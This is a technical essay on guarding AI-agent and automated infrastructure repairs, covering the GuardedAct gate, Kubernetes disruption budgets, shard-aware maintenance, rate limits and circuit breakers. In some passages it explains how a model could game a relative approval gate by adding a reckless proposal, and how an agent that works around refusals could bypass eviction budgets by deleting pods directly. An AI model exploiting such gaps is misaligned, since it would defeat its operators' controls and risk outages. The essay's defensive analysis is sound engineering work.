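*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines dependencies and traffic in a single score. The paper's system, GuardedAct, checks repairs that a language model proposes for a failing application. The model can propose five kinds of action: restarting a service, draining it (moving its work elsewhere), shifting traffic, limiting the request rate, and rolling back a configuration. GuardedAct tests each proposal on a simplified copy of the application, which replays the last five minutes of measurements and simulates the next 60 seconds.

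The blast radius B of an action is a sum over every service within three calls of the target:

B = sum of w(s) × p(s)

Here w(s) is the service's request rate, scaled between 0 and 1. The researchers call p(s) the probability that the action degrades the service, but they calculate it as the fraction of simulated time the service spends degraded. A service counts as degraded when its slowest 1 per cent of requests take over 50 per cent longer than before, or when its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

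Suppose a restart could affect three services with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the simulation, the busiest is degraded for 24 of the 60 seconds, the next for six seconds and the last not at all. The values of p are therefore 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and B = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.23. The sum leaves out services more than three calls away because a pilot study found less than 2 per cent of the total degradation beyond that distance. Larger applications may have longer chains of calls.

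GuardedAct then calculates a rollback confidence, which is meant to express how safely someone could undo the action:

RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the same incident. Each kind of action has a fixed reversibility score, r, which the researchers set using 30 past recoveries that they labelled by hand. An action runs automatically if RC is at least 0.6 and otherwise goes to a person. The last column below follows from the formula.

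| Action | Reversibility r | Runs automatically if B is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | Any size |
| Rate limiting | 0.45 | 73% of Bmax |
| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | 57% of Bmax |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% of Bmax |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of Bmax |

If the widest proposal has a blast radius of 0.46, the restart in the example scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and goes to a person.

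### A relative score doesn't bound anything

This gate is flawed because it compares each action only with the other proposals, not with a fixed amount of damage. If the model proposes only one action, B equals Bmax and the formula reduces to RC = r. A restart proposed alone therefore scores 0.10 and goes to a person, even if it would only slow one minor service for a second. A configuration rollback scores 0.90 when proposed alone and never scores lower, so at the default threshold the gate always lets it run, even if it would take down the whole application. Configuration changes can have very wide effects; one crashed nearly every server in Google's fleet.

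The model also has some control over its own limit, because a bad proposal can get another one approved. If the model adds a reckless action with a blast radius of 0.92 to its list, the score of the same restart rises to 1 − 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.78. The restart now runs automatically, although its effect hasn't changed.

GuardedAct also labels each action low, medium or high risk on a fixed scale, by comparing its blast radius with those in 50 past incidents. But the published decision rule doesn't use the label. Sending every high-risk action to a person, whatever its RC, would close the largest gap.

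In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) separately estimate an action's blast radius, its reversibility and the uncertainty of the prediction, and reject the action if any of them fails its own threshold. In their example, restarting a database and clearing a cache are both 70 per cent likely to fix a fault. The restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, compared with 0.10 and 0.98 for clearing the cache.

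In tests on a 41-service application, 11.2 per cent of this system's decisions were repairs that failed or made things worse, compared with 15.2 per cent for a version that merged the three measures into one. The system with separate thresholds also referred 36.5 per cent of decisions to a person, against 15.2 per cent for the merged version, so some of the improvement may come from referring more decisions. Its blast-radius measure is an average over all services, which makes serious damage look small in a large system. Alibaba's widest restart, which affected 177 services, would score only about 0.03 among the 5,459 services in Bindschaedler's data.

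### What the GuardedAct tests found

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a sample social network running in 30 pods. They introduced five faults, 100 times each: an overloaded processor, a five-second delay in one service, a memory leak, a wrong configuration setting and an unstable network connection. They compared GuardedAct with three alternatives. One let a language model carry out its repairs directly, another followed fixed rules, and the third restricted the model to the five kinds of action without simulation or a gate.

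| Measure | Model acting directly | Fixed rules | Five actions, no gate | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Successful rollbacks | 55.0% | 62.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

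Collateral damage, the share of previously healthy services that the repair degraded, fell from 25.6 per cent without the safeguards to 5.2 per cent with them. More than half of that improvement came from restricting the model to five kinds of action, which requires no measurement. The model was about as capable as GPT-4, so a current model would probably do better on its own.

The comparison is also not quite fair, because only GuardedAct could refer actions to a person, and the paper doesn't explain how it counted those cases. GuardedAct referred 35 per cent of actions, so an average recovery time of 61.4 seconds seems too short unless the person answered almost instantly or the average excludes those cases.

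The researchers also varied the RC threshold:

| Threshold | Recovery | Harm | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.55 | 90% | Below 4% | 28% |
| 0.70 | 82% | Below 4% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 65% | Below 2% | 80% |

The paper recommends a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70. It does not define "harm", but the term can't mean the same as collateral damage, which was 5.2 per cent at the default threshold of 0.6.

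In this sweep, recovery rises as the gate loosens, but in a separate experiment, removing the gate lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points, to about 70 per cent. Cai and colleagues attribute this to risky actions going ahead and causing further failures. But at a threshold of 0.3 the gate already lets 95 per cent of actions through and recovery is at its highest, so letting through the last 5 per cent could hardly lower it by more than 20 points. The version with neither gate nor simulation recovered 78 per cent of the time, so removing the gate alone apparently lowered recovery more than removing both. Nothing in the paper reconciles these results. The fall in collateral damage is plausible, but the sweep is a poor basis for choosing a threshold.

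Cai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested one application with five faults, and replayed measurements cannot reproduce everything that happens in a live system. GuardedAct relies on a correct diagnosis. If the diagnosis blames the wrong service, a repair to that service may look safe in the simulation and run automatically. The formula also assumes a complete map of dependencies, so a service missing from the map adds nothing to B, however badly the action would affect it.

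## Capping how many machines or shards are down at once

Once software can count the servers an action would take down, it has to compare that count with the number the service can spare at that moment. A concurrency cap limits how many servers may be down at once, and an availability floor sets the minimum that must stay up. For a service with ten replicas, a cap of two and a floor of eight have the same effect until the service changes size. If an autoscaler (a program that adds and removes replicas as demand changes) shrinks the service to eight, the cap still allows two to be down, but the floor allows none.

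### The admission check

Software can apply either limit by making the same check before each action:

1. Count the replicas that are healthy now.
2. Subtract the floor. The result is the number of free slots, or zero if it is negative.
3. Grant no more slots than that, and make any further requests wait or fail.
4. Reserve each slot in the same operation that grants it, so that no other program can take it.
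5. Free the slot only when the replica, or its replacement, passes a health check.

Suppose one of the ten replicas has crashed. Nine are healthy and the minimum is eight, so one more may go down. An agent that asks to restart three healthy replicas can restart one now, but must wait to restart the second until the first restart finishes or the crashed replica recovers.

The last step depends on an accurate health check. A database replica may start answering requests before it has copied the changes it missed while it was down. If the software frees the slot at that point, the next restart can begin while the first replica's data is still out of date.

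### When two programs take the same slot

If reading the count and reserving the slot are separate operations, two programs can both take the last slot. In this example, an agent and a maintenance script work on the same ten replicas, at least eight of which must stay up.

| Moment | Agent | Maintenance script | Healthy replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the count: nine healthy, one slot | | 9 |
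| 2 | | Reads the count: nine healthy, one slot | 9 |
| 3 | Restarts replica 3 | | 8 |
| 4 | | Restarts replica 7 | 7 |

Each program obeyed the rule, but the service is still one replica below its floor. To prevent this, each program must lower a shared counter of free slots by one before it acts. The software that holds the counter handles requests one at a time, so the first program lowers it from one to zero and the second has to wait. Kubernetes uses this kind of counter for evictions, which are requests to remove a pod from its node, according to *kubernetes evictions*, an engineer's guide on ahmet.im.

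Even with a shared counter, a pod that Kubernetes has agreed to evict may briefly look healthy because its deletion hasn't registered yet. A recount at that moment would make the pod's slot available for another eviction. To prevent this, Kubernetes puts each pod on a list when it approves the eviction and leaves listed pods out of the recount, according to the Kubernetes API documentation on pkg.go.dev. If the deletion never happens, the entry expires after a while, so a lost request doesn't hold a slot forever.

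The floor can also be out of date. Kubernetes' *KEP-4563* (2024), a proposal for a new eviction system, warns that when a program adjusts the floor to match an application's size, the floor changes slightly later than the number of replicas. If a service grows from 10 replicas to 20 and its floor should rise from 8 to 18, Kubernetes would briefly allow 12 evictions instead of 2.

Programs that share no counter can avoid the race by working on separate groups of machines. Kubernetes' *Scheduling, Preemption and Eviction* recommends this for independent schedulers, the programs that assign pods to nodes, because two of them might otherwise overfill the same node. However, this separation doesn't protect a replicated shard that has a replica in each group.

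### Kubernetes disruption budgets

In Kubernetes, the owner of an application can set a limit called a disruption budget. It selects the application's pods by label and gives either a minimum that must stay available (minAvailable) or a maximum that may be unavailable (maxUnavailable). Kubernetes then calculates:

disruptions allowed = healthy pods − pods that must stay healthy

With ten replicas, nine of them healthy, and a minimum of eight, Kubernetes can evict 9 − 8 = 1 pod. Setting a maximum of two unavailable pods gives the same answer, because Kubernetes subtracts two from the ten expected pods to get a minimum of eight. In the Kubernetes 1.22 source code, the number of allowed evictions never falls below zero. The code also sets it to zero if the calculation fails, so a counting fault blocks evictions instead of allowing too many.

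A program that wants to remove a pod sends an eviction request. Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* lists three possible replies. Code 200 means the eviction may go ahead, 429 usually means the budget doesn't currently allow another eviction, and 500 means something is misconfigured, such as two budgets covering the same pod. An operator therefore can't add a second, stricter budget for an AI agent on top of the application's own. If a pod has no budget, Kubernetes always allows the eviction.

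A program that gets a 429 should wait before retrying, and wait longer after each refusal. *Bug 1733708* (Choudhary, 2019) describes a cluster in which a program for managing machines sent more than 400 eviction requests a second, all of which failed. Even when the budget correctly blocks evictions, the retries can overload the control plane.

Kubernetes' *Disruptions* describes three nodes, each running one pod of an application whose disruption budget requires two of its three pods to be available. An administrator drains the first node, evicting everything on it, and Kubernetes starts a replacement pod elsewhere. If the administrator tries to drain the second node before the replacement is ready, the command waits, because only two pods are healthy. Once the replacement is ready, the drain removes another pod, but the remaining node has no room for a new one. The budget then stops the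 drain until the administrator adds a node, without anyone having to foresee the shortage of space.

### Percentages and rounding

Owners can also write a budget as a percentage, and Kubernetes rounds both the minimum available and the maximum unavailable up to a whole pod. *Specifying a Disruption Budget for your Application* gives the example of seven pods with a minimum of 50 per cent available, where four must stay up and three may go down. A maximum of 50 per cent unavailable lets four go down, because 3.5 is rounded up to four.

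Kubernetes also uses the name maxUnavailable for a separate setting in rolling updates, which replace an application's pods with a new version a few at a time. For a Deployment, the usual way to run interchangeable pods, this setting rounds down, according to Kubernetes' *Update a Deployment Without Downtime*. The table shows the results of these rules when all the pods are healthy.

| Replicas and percentage that may go | Budget written as a minimum | Budget written as a maximum | Rolling update |
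|---|---|---|---|
| 1 replica, 50% | 0 may go | 1 may go | 0 may go |
| 3 replicas, 25% | 0 may go | 1 may go | 0 may go |
| 7 replicas, 50% | 3 may go | 4 may go | 3 may go |
| 10 replicas, 25% | 2 may go | 3 may go | 2 may go |

The choice between a maximum unavailable percentage and a minimum available percentage matters most for small services. With a single replica, a maximum of 50 per cent unavailable lets the whole service go down, while a minimum of 50 per cent available blocks every eviction. Whole numbers are safer than percentages for services with fewer than about ten replicas.

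### What a budget does not cover

A disruption budget restricts evictions, but deleting a pod directly, or deleting the Deployment that manages it, bypasses the budget. ahmet.im's guide lists other ways a pod can be stopped despite the budget, including when its node runs short of memory or is removed from the cluster's records. To make room for a more important pod, Kubernetes tries to stay within the budgets of less important ones but will exceed them if it has to.

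An agent with permission to delete pods could therefore take down all ten replicas without being blocked by the budget. The Kubernetes documentation makes this more likely because, when evictions keep failing, it suggests either pausing the automation and investigating, or waiting a while and then deleting the pod directly. An agent that tries to get around refusals, as many did in the tests by Jha and colleagues, can find a way to bypass the budget in that documentation. The budget limits the agent only if its credentials allow it to evict pods but not to delete them or edit the budget.

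Rolling updates also bypass the budget. Pods down for an update count as unavailable, so they reduce the number of evictions allowed, but the budget doesn't slow the update itself. Suppose the ten-replica service's budget has a floor of eight, but its update settings let a rolling update make up to 50 per cent of pods unavailable. If an agent changes one line of the service's configuration, Kubernetes begins an update that can take down five pods at once. Owners have to keep the two settings consistent by hand. They also have to check the update method, because a Deployment can use Recreate, which stops every old pod before starting any new one.

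Databases usually run in a StatefulSet, which gives each pod a lasting identity and by default updates one pod at a time. *KEP-961* adds a maxUnavailable setting that allows several pods to update at once. The setting reached beta in Kubernetes 1.35, according to Cloudsmith's *Kubernetes 1.35*. Under the proposal, a StatefulSet update can also require a pod to have been ready for a set number of seconds before counting it as healthy, whereas a disruption budget counts it as healthy as soon as it is ready. The longer check guards against pods that crash moments after becoming ready.

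### Why counting nodes is not enough for replicated data

Many databases let a shard accept a change only when a majority of its voting replicas have confirmed it. A majority is half the number of voting replicas, rounded down, plus one. If a network fault splits the replicas into two groups, at most one group can have a majority, so the two can't accept conflicting changes.

| Voting replicas | Majority | Losses the shard can survive |
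|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |

A fourth replica doesn't help a shard survive more losses. A shard that loses its majority stops accepting changes, although its data survives if the replicas come back.

A cap on how many nodes are down at once can't protect these majorities, because it doesn't depend on which replicas each node holds. For example, a small database might have six nodes and four shards, with three replicas of each shard, and a cap that allows two nodes to be down at once.

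| Shard | Nodes that hold it | Replicas left if nodes 1 and 6 restart | Replicas left if nodes 1 and 2 restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | **1** |
| B | 1, 4, 5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2, 4, 6 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3, 5, 6 | 2 | 3 |

The cap allows restarting nodes 1 and 6 together, which is safe. It also allows restarting nodes 1 and 2 together, but then shard A loses its majority and its users can't save anything. Of the 15 possible pairs of nodes, 12 would leave a shard without a majority if restarted together.

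In a larger database, restarting ten nodes may be harmless or very damaging, depending on where they are. Suppose 30 nodes are spread evenly over three data centres, and each of 1,000 shards has one replica on a random node in each data centre. If an agent restarts all ten nodes in one data centre, every shard loses one replica and keeps its majority. If it restarts five nodes in one data centre and five in another, each shard has a 25% chance of losing two replicas, so about 250 shards stop accepting changes. Restarting just two nodes in different data centres would stop about ten shards. A rule that confines restarts to one data centre would therefore protect the majorities better than a cap of two nodes, as long as nothing has failed elsewhere and the other data centres can carry the load.

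The simplest safe rule is to take down one node at a time. It doesn't require knowing which nodes hold which shards, but it is slow. Restarting 100 nodes at ten minutes each takes almost 17 hours. ScyllaDB's Kubernetes operator sets a separate budget for each data centre that allows at most one node to be down, according to ScyllaDB's *Pod disruption budgets*. Two data centres could therefore each have a node down at once, which could leave a shard with replicas in both without a majority.

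A Kubernetes budget for each shard would be faster but often isn't possible. Every node in the six-node example holds replicas of two shards, so two budgets would cover its pod, and Kubernetes won't evict a pod covered by more than one.

### Meta's Shard Manager

Facebook, now Meta, built a system that checks each shard before allowing maintenance. Each container, or packaged program, could hold several shards. Lee, Guo and colleagues (2021) report in *Shard Manager* that planned events, such as software updates, stopped containers about 1,000 times as often as unplanned failures did, so the company could schedule most interruptions.

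Twine, the program that starts and stops Facebook's containers, regularly sends a list of pending operations to the TaskController, a part of Shard Manager. Each application's owner has already capped how many container operations may run at once and how many replicas of any shard may be unavailable. The TaskController looks up which shards each container holds, works out the largest set of operations that stays within both caps, and approves it. Twine carries out the approved operations, delays the rest, and reports back when it has finished so that the TaskController can approve the next batch.

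In the six-node example, suppose Twine needs to restart nodes 1, 2 and 6. The caps are two operations at once and one unavailable replica per shard. Node 2 shares shard A with node 1 and shard C with node 6, so the TaskController approves restarting nodes 1 and 6 together and delays node 2's restart.

Shard Manager also applies the caps across regions. Each region has its own copy of Twine, and without a shared check, two copies could restart containers holding replicas of the same shard at the same time. Some Facebook teams had avoided this by working on one region at a time. That became slower as the company added regions, and some infrastructure maintenance started automatically, without going through the teams.

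Owners also choose whether Shard Manager should move shards out of a container before the container restarts. Most move their primary replicas, which usually handle the writes, and leave the secondaries in place. This coordination saves hardware. ZippyDB, one of Facebook's most widely used databases, mostly keeps only three replicas of each shard and relies on Shard Manager to avoid losing two at once.

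Lee and colleagues tested the system by upgrading an application with 10,000 shards on 60 servers, capping simultaneous restarts at 10 per cent.

| Setup | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Full Shard Manager | About 100% |
| Without the smooth handover of primary replicas | About 98% |
| Without the handover or the TaskController | Below 90% |

With six of 60 servers restarting at any time, about a tenth of the shards would be offline, so the last result is roughly what a node cap would achieve by itself. The upgrade took 1,500 seconds with the full system and 800 seconds without the two safeguards. Each shard in this test had only one replica, so the experiment shows the value of moving shards before a restart but doesn't test how well the system protects majorities.

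Hardware maintenance and operating system kernel upgrades go ahead without Shard Manager's approval, because maintenance across the whole fleet would never finish on time if it could delay them. Instead, Twine tells Shard Manager in advance when the work will start and end and what the machines will lose. If a network switch will be off briefly, for example, Shard Manager may leave the secondary replicas where they are and promote replicas on unaffected machines to primary.

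Other applications can use the check without adopting the rest of the system. About 100 at Facebook had done so by 2021, supplying their own map of which shards were where. Kubernetes may get a similar feature through a proposed eviction system, which would let an application respond before a pod is removed, for example by moving data or starting a replacement. A first trial version is planned for Kubernetes 1.38. If the application stopped reporting progress and no other responder took over, Kubernetes would use an ordinary eviction instead, subject to the budget.

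### Failures use up the same allowance

A shard without a majority stops accepting changes whether its replicas went down for a restart or because of a broken disk. Both Kubernetes and Shard Manager therefore count unplanned failures against the same allowance as planned work. If two of the ten replicas crash, eight are left, and no planned eviction may begin until one of the two recovers. The budget can block evictions but not crashes, so a third crash would leave seven replicas, which is below the floor, and two would have to recover before a planned eviction could begin.

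An owner who wants a service to survive a crash during maintenance has to keep more replicas running than a majority requires. For a database with five voting replicas, the Kubernetes documentation suggests either allowing one to be unavailable or requiring three to stay up. The second option allows more disruptions at once, but if maintenance takes down two replicas, a single crash then leaves the database without a majority, which wouldn't happen with only one down. A shard with three voting replicas loses its majority if one crashes while another is restarting, so restarts should be short.

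When failures have used up the whole allowance, the check can also block the repairs that would restore it. Restarting a replica that is already down doesn't reduce the number of healthy ones, so in principle it shouldn't count against the allowance. By default, however, Kubernetes doesn't evict a running but unhealthy pod if the application already has fewer healthy pods than its required minimum. This gives the pod time to recover, but a pod that crashes repeatedly because of a bug never will, and a drain of its node can get stuck. The Kubernetes documentation therefore recommends that owners choose a setting that always allows the eviction of unhealthy pods. With that setting, Kubernetes may remove a pod that was slow to start but would have become healthy.

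This exemption needs a limit for machines that store data. A replica that fails its health check may still hold the only complete copy of recent changes, so an agent should be allowed to restart it but not to erase its disk.

According to Kubernetes, some administrators ignore budgets that block maintenance, which can cause outages or data loss. Adding healthy replicas is safer, but it frees slots only if the budget is a fixed minimum. If two of the ten replicas have crashed and the operator adds an eleventh, nine are healthy. That leaves one free slot under a minimum of eight, but none if the budget allows at most two replicas to be down, because nine of the 11 must then stay healthy.

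## Limiting speed and stopping automatically

A concurrency cap doesn't prevent an agent from erasing a whole pool five servers at a time. The damage depends on how fast the agent works and how soon a person or another program stops it.

### The exposure formula

The number of machines that automation can affect before someone halts it is at most:

N = min(B, r × T)

Here B is the cumulative budget, r is the rate limit and T is the stop time, which runs from the first harmful action until the automation halts. Suppose an agent is mistakenly wiping the company's 400 web servers at a permitted rate of 20 an hour.

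| Stop time | Servers lost without a budget | Servers lost with a budget of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| 76 minutes, as in the Google Cloud outage of 2019 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 hours, overnight | 160 | 50 |
| 60 hours, over a weekend | 400 | 50 |

If nobody notices the damage, as can happen with deleted backups, nobody stops the agent and only the budget limits the damage. The formula also assumes that both limits count machines. A limit of 20 requests an hour would allow a single request that wipes all 400 machines.

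### Detection, decision and halt

Stop time has three parts. Detection lasts until an alert goes off or a person notices the harm. Decision lasts until someone has worked out which automation is responsible and decided to stop it. The halt lasts until the order to stop takes effect.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) describes an outage in October 2025 in which some load balancers began to fail at 5:30 in the morning and automation was taking working machines out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem 82 minutes later, at 6:52, and engineers switched off the automatic removals after another 164 minutes, at 9:36.

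| Outage | Detection | Decision and halt | Stop time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 2019 | About 2 minutes | About 74 minutes | 76 minutes |
| AWS load balancers, 2025 | 82 minutes | 164 minutes | 246 minutes |

Faster alerts could have saved AWS well over an hour but would have saved Google almost no time. In both cases, people spent the most time deciding what to do and carrying out the halt, after they knew something was wrong. A single switch that stops everything, such as Google's emergency stop for agents, can shorten both steps because engineers can use it without first identifying the faulty program.

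Some agents act too fast for people to stop them in time, however good the alerts are. The agent that deleted 48,000 files in September would still have deleted about 28,000 if someone had stopped it after one minute. An automatic rule can react in seconds because nobody has to make a decision, but it needs a reliable signal that something is wrong.

### Token buckets

A limit of "20 an hour" can mean several things. If the software resets its count at the start of every hour, an agent can restart 20 servers at 9:59 and another 20 at 10:00. A token bucket closes this gap:

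1. The bucket holds at most b tokens, and starts full.
2. The software adds tokens at a steady rate, r, until the bucket is full again.
3. An action costs one token for each machine it affects.
4. If the bucket holds too few tokens, the action waits or fails.

An agent with a bucket of b tokens that refills at rate r can affect at most b + r × t machines in any period of length t. If the bucket never refills, b is a cumulative budget. With a bucket of five tokens and a new token every three minutes, an agent can restart five servers at once after a quiet spell, and then one every three minutes. The exposure formula becomes N = min(B, b + r × T), so a stop time of 76 minutes now allows 30 servers instead of 25. The extra five increase the exposure but let the agent deal with a small emergency immediately.

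Many systems already have rate limits that are far too loose to contain a mistake, because engineers set them to protect the control plane from overload. The Kubernetes reference page *kube-controller-manager* gives a default of 20 requests a second, with a burst of 30, for the program that runs most of the system's automation. A token bucket with those settings would let the program delete 400 objects, one per request, in under 19 seconds. Cluster API, a Kubernetes project for creating and replacing the machines in a cluster, has since raised its own defaults to 100 requests a second with a burst of 200, which would allow 400 deletions in two seconds.

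### Staged rollout and slow faults

A rate limit gives people time to notice a problem, but they may not see one if the first few machines look fine. A staged rollout uses that time better by changing a few machines, waiting while engineers or monitoring software check them, and then moving on to a larger group.

Suppose the company installs an update on one server, then on four more, then 20, then 100, and finally on the other 275. If the update contains a fault, the number of servers that have the update when the fault first appears depends on how long the company waits between stages.

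| Time until the fault appears | Servers changed by then, with one-hour waits | Servers changed by then, with one-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 90 minutes | 5 | 1 |
| 3.5 hours | 125 | 1 |
| 6 hours | 400 | 1 |
| 36 hours | 400 | 5 |

If a fault takes longer to appear than the wait between stages, the machines pass their check and the update moves on to the next stage. If it takes longer than all the waits combined, it reaches every server. A memory leak may take hours to use up a machine's memory, and a broken monthly billing job can stay hidden for weeks. Longer waits catch more of these faults, but with one-day waits the last group gets the update four days after the first, which is too long for an urgent security patch.

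Small stages also often miss rare faults. If an update breaks one server in 100, there is about a 5 per cent chance that it breaks at least one of the first five servers, and about a 72 per cent chance that it breaks at least one of the first 125. The early stages are therefore good at catching updates that break everything, but often miss those that break a few machines with unusual hardware.

### A working configuration in AWS Systems Manager

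Run Command, a feature of AWS Systems Manager, sends a command to every machine that matches a tag. An agent could use it to restart the 400 web servers, and a wrong tag would cause the same trouble as a wrong selector in Kubernetes. AWS's *Run commands at scale* describes two settings that limit the damage. Max-concurrency caps how many machines run the command at the same time, and its default is 50. Max-errors sets how many failures are allowed before the system stops sending the command to more machines. Its default is zero, so a single failure stops the rollout.

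Run Command begins with one machine. Once that machine acknowledges the command, it sends the command to two more, and then to rapidly growing numbers until it reaches the cap. But an acknowledgement doesn't mean the command has worked. If a command takes three minutes to fail, all 50 slots may be in use before the first failure arrives. Machines that are already running the command then carry on, and they may fail too. The most machines that can fail is therefore the error threshold plus the concurrency cap. For the 400 servers, this gives:

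| max-concurrency | max-errors | Most servers that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (default) | 0 (default) | 50 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 10% | 80 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The setting of 10 per cent for both is the loosest in the table, though it looks cautious. It lets 40 servers run the command at once and stops only at the forty-first error.

Automation, a related feature for longer procedures, waits for the first machine to finish before it starts on two more, according to AWS's *Control automations at scale*. A procedure that takes three minutes to fail would break one machine before Automation stopped. Neither feature pauses after a success before starting on more machines, so both would miss a fault that appears ten minutes later. The two guides differ on when the error threshold takes effect. For 50 machines and a threshold of 10 per cent, the system stops at the sixth error according to the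 Run Command guide, and at the fifth according to the Automation guide. Stopping at the sixth is consistent with the rule in both guides that a threshold of three stops the system at the fourth error.

A larger weakness of error thresholds is that they count only commands that fail. In the Diskerase accident, Google's automation wiped the disks as it was built to do, so even a threshold of zero errors would not have stopped it. Such a threshold would also miss an agent that successfully restarts the wrong servers. To catch such mistakes, the threshold has to count something closer to the harm, such as failed customer requests or lost capacity.

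### When most of a fleet looks broken

Automation that repairs machines needs a different kind of limit, because a false alarm can make it disrupt a healthy system. AWS has a service that checks customers' resources against rules and can fix those that break them. AWS's *SsmControls* gives the service's default limit as 10 per cent of the resources that break a given rule. This limit rises with the number of resources flagged, even though an alarm becomes less believable as it flags more of them. If a faulty rule wrongly flags four servers out of 400, the limit is less than one server, but if it flags all 400, the service may change 40 at once.

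A circuit breaker for automated repairs stops them when too many machines look broken. Suppose a system has 400 servers, each down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the rest. On average four are down, and the chance that 20 or more are down at a given moment is less than one in 100 million. If 220 servers look broken, they almost certainly share a cause, such as a power failure, a bad update, a broken network link or a fault in the health check itself.

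Replacing the servers one by one rarely helps with any of these. After a bad update, the replacements may receive it too. If the network or the health check is at fault, the repairs take working servers away from users. An AI agent that relies on the same health check has the same problem, and may well propose restarting everything. The breaker therefore belongs in the software that carries out the repairs, where it applies to both scripts and agents.

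### How Kubernetes slows its evictions

Kubernetes checks the state of every node every five seconds. When a node stays unhealthy, Kubernetes evicts its pods so that they can run elsewhere. The speed depends on how many other nodes look unhealthy in the same availability zone, which is a group of machines that shares power and network connections and is separate from other groups. Kubernetes documents the following defaults:

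| What Kubernetes sees | Nodes it evicts pods from |
|---|---|
| Less than 55% of the zone looks unhealthy | One every 10 seconds |
| At least 55% looks unhealthy, in a zone of more than 50 nodes | One every 100 seconds |
| At least 55% looks unhealthy, in a zone of 50 nodes or fewer | None |
| The whole zone looks unhealthy, but other zones have healthy nodes | One every 10 seconds |
| Every node in every zone looks unhealthy | None |

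Suppose a network fault makes healthy nodes look unhealthy in a zone of 1,000 nodes, and engineers need 76 minutes (4,560 seconds) to stop the evictions. If 500 nodes look unhealthy, Kubernetes stays at its normal rate and can empty 456 of them in that time. If 550 look unhealthy, it slows down and empties only about 45.

Even the normal eviction rate is deliberately slow. Huawei Cloud's *Node Eviction Rate* advises customers to keep the default because faster evictions can overload the cluster. If Kubernetes evicts too many pods, the remaining nodes may not have room for them, and recovery takes longer.

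The fourth row of the table reflects a deliberate bet that the zone has really failed. Companies spread their nodes over several zones so that they can move the work if one zone fails, and a breaker that blocked the move would defeat the purpose. But a zone that has only lost its connection to the control plane looks the same, and its pods may still be serving users. In a zone of 40 nodes, Kubernetes stops evicting pods when 22 to 39 nodes look unhealthy, but if all 40 do, it can empty the zone in under seven minutes.

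Operators can change some of these numbers. EKS, Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes, appears to set the size threshold at 100,000 nodes instead of 50, based on AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*, and customers can't change it. With that threshold, evictions stop altogether in almost any zone where at least 55 per cent of the nodes, but not all of them, look unhealthy.

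### Machine health checks and maxUnhealthy

Eviction moves programs off a machine. Cluster API can replace the machine itself, so a false alarm does more harm, particularly if the machine holds data on its own disk. An operator defines what counts as unhealthy, for example a node that has not reported a ready status for five minutes. Cluster API then deletes any machine that meets the definition and creates a new one.

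The circuit breaker for these replacements is a setting called unhealthyLessThanOrEqualTo, under remediation.triggerIf in the configuration. It used to be called maxUnhealthy. Cluster API's *Configure a MachineHealthCheck* gives 40 per cent as an example limit. With 25 machines, Cluster API makes repairs while up to ten are unhealthy and stops at eleven. With six machines, it makes repairs while up to two are unhealthy, because it rounds 2.4 down.

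The breaker is probably off unless the operator has set a value. Cluster API's documentation for version 1.7 warned that maxUnhealthy defaulted to 100 per cent, which turned the breaker off. The Cluster API migration notes describe the new name as a change for consistency and mention no new default. OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, still uses the old name in its health checks. OKD, the community edition of OpenShift, has the same default. *Deploying machine health checks*, in OKD's documentation, explains that the software then repairs machines whatever the state of the cluster.

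Cluster API has postponed the removal of the old format from August 2026 to April 2027, and the new date is tentative, so the two names will coexist for a while. The new format has no maxUnhealthy field, so it is worth reading the configuration back from the server to check that the limit is there.

Cluster API also accepts a range. With unhealthyInRange set to [3-5], it repairs machines only while three to five are unhealthy, so if only one or two are unhealthy, it does not repair them.

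This type of breaker counts only the machines that are unhealthy now, so a slow series of false alarms may not trigger it. Suppose a faulty check marks two of the 25 machines as unhealthy every hour, and each replacement takes ten minutes. No more than two machines are ever unhealthy at once, but Cluster API could replace all 25 in about 13 hours. A cumulative budget of five replacements a day would stop this within about three hours.

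Replacements can fail too. When a replacement for a control plane machine fails, Cluster API by default retries immediately and without limit. The example in its documentation allows five retries, two minutes apart. The example also sets the breaker for these machines to 100 per cent, but Cluster API still waits for one replacement to finish before it starts another, and it won't remove a machine if the control plane's database would lose its majority.

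### How health checks removed good capacity at AWS

AWS needed 246 minutes to stabilise its load balancers during the October 2025 outage, which shows what repair automation can do without such a limit. The outage had begun the night before with an empty address record for the DynamoDB database service. AWS had restored the record by 2:25 in the morning, but EC2, its virtual machine service, was still working through a backlog. As a result, new virtual machines started before their network settings reached them.

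AWS's Network Load Balancer service brought these new machines into use anyway. Their health checks alternated between failing and passing, even when the machines and load balancers were healthy. The service removed capacity after each failure and restored it after each success. This constant switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that stopped sending traffic to a load balancer's capacity in a whole availability zone. Customers saw errors when the remaining capacity could not handle the load.

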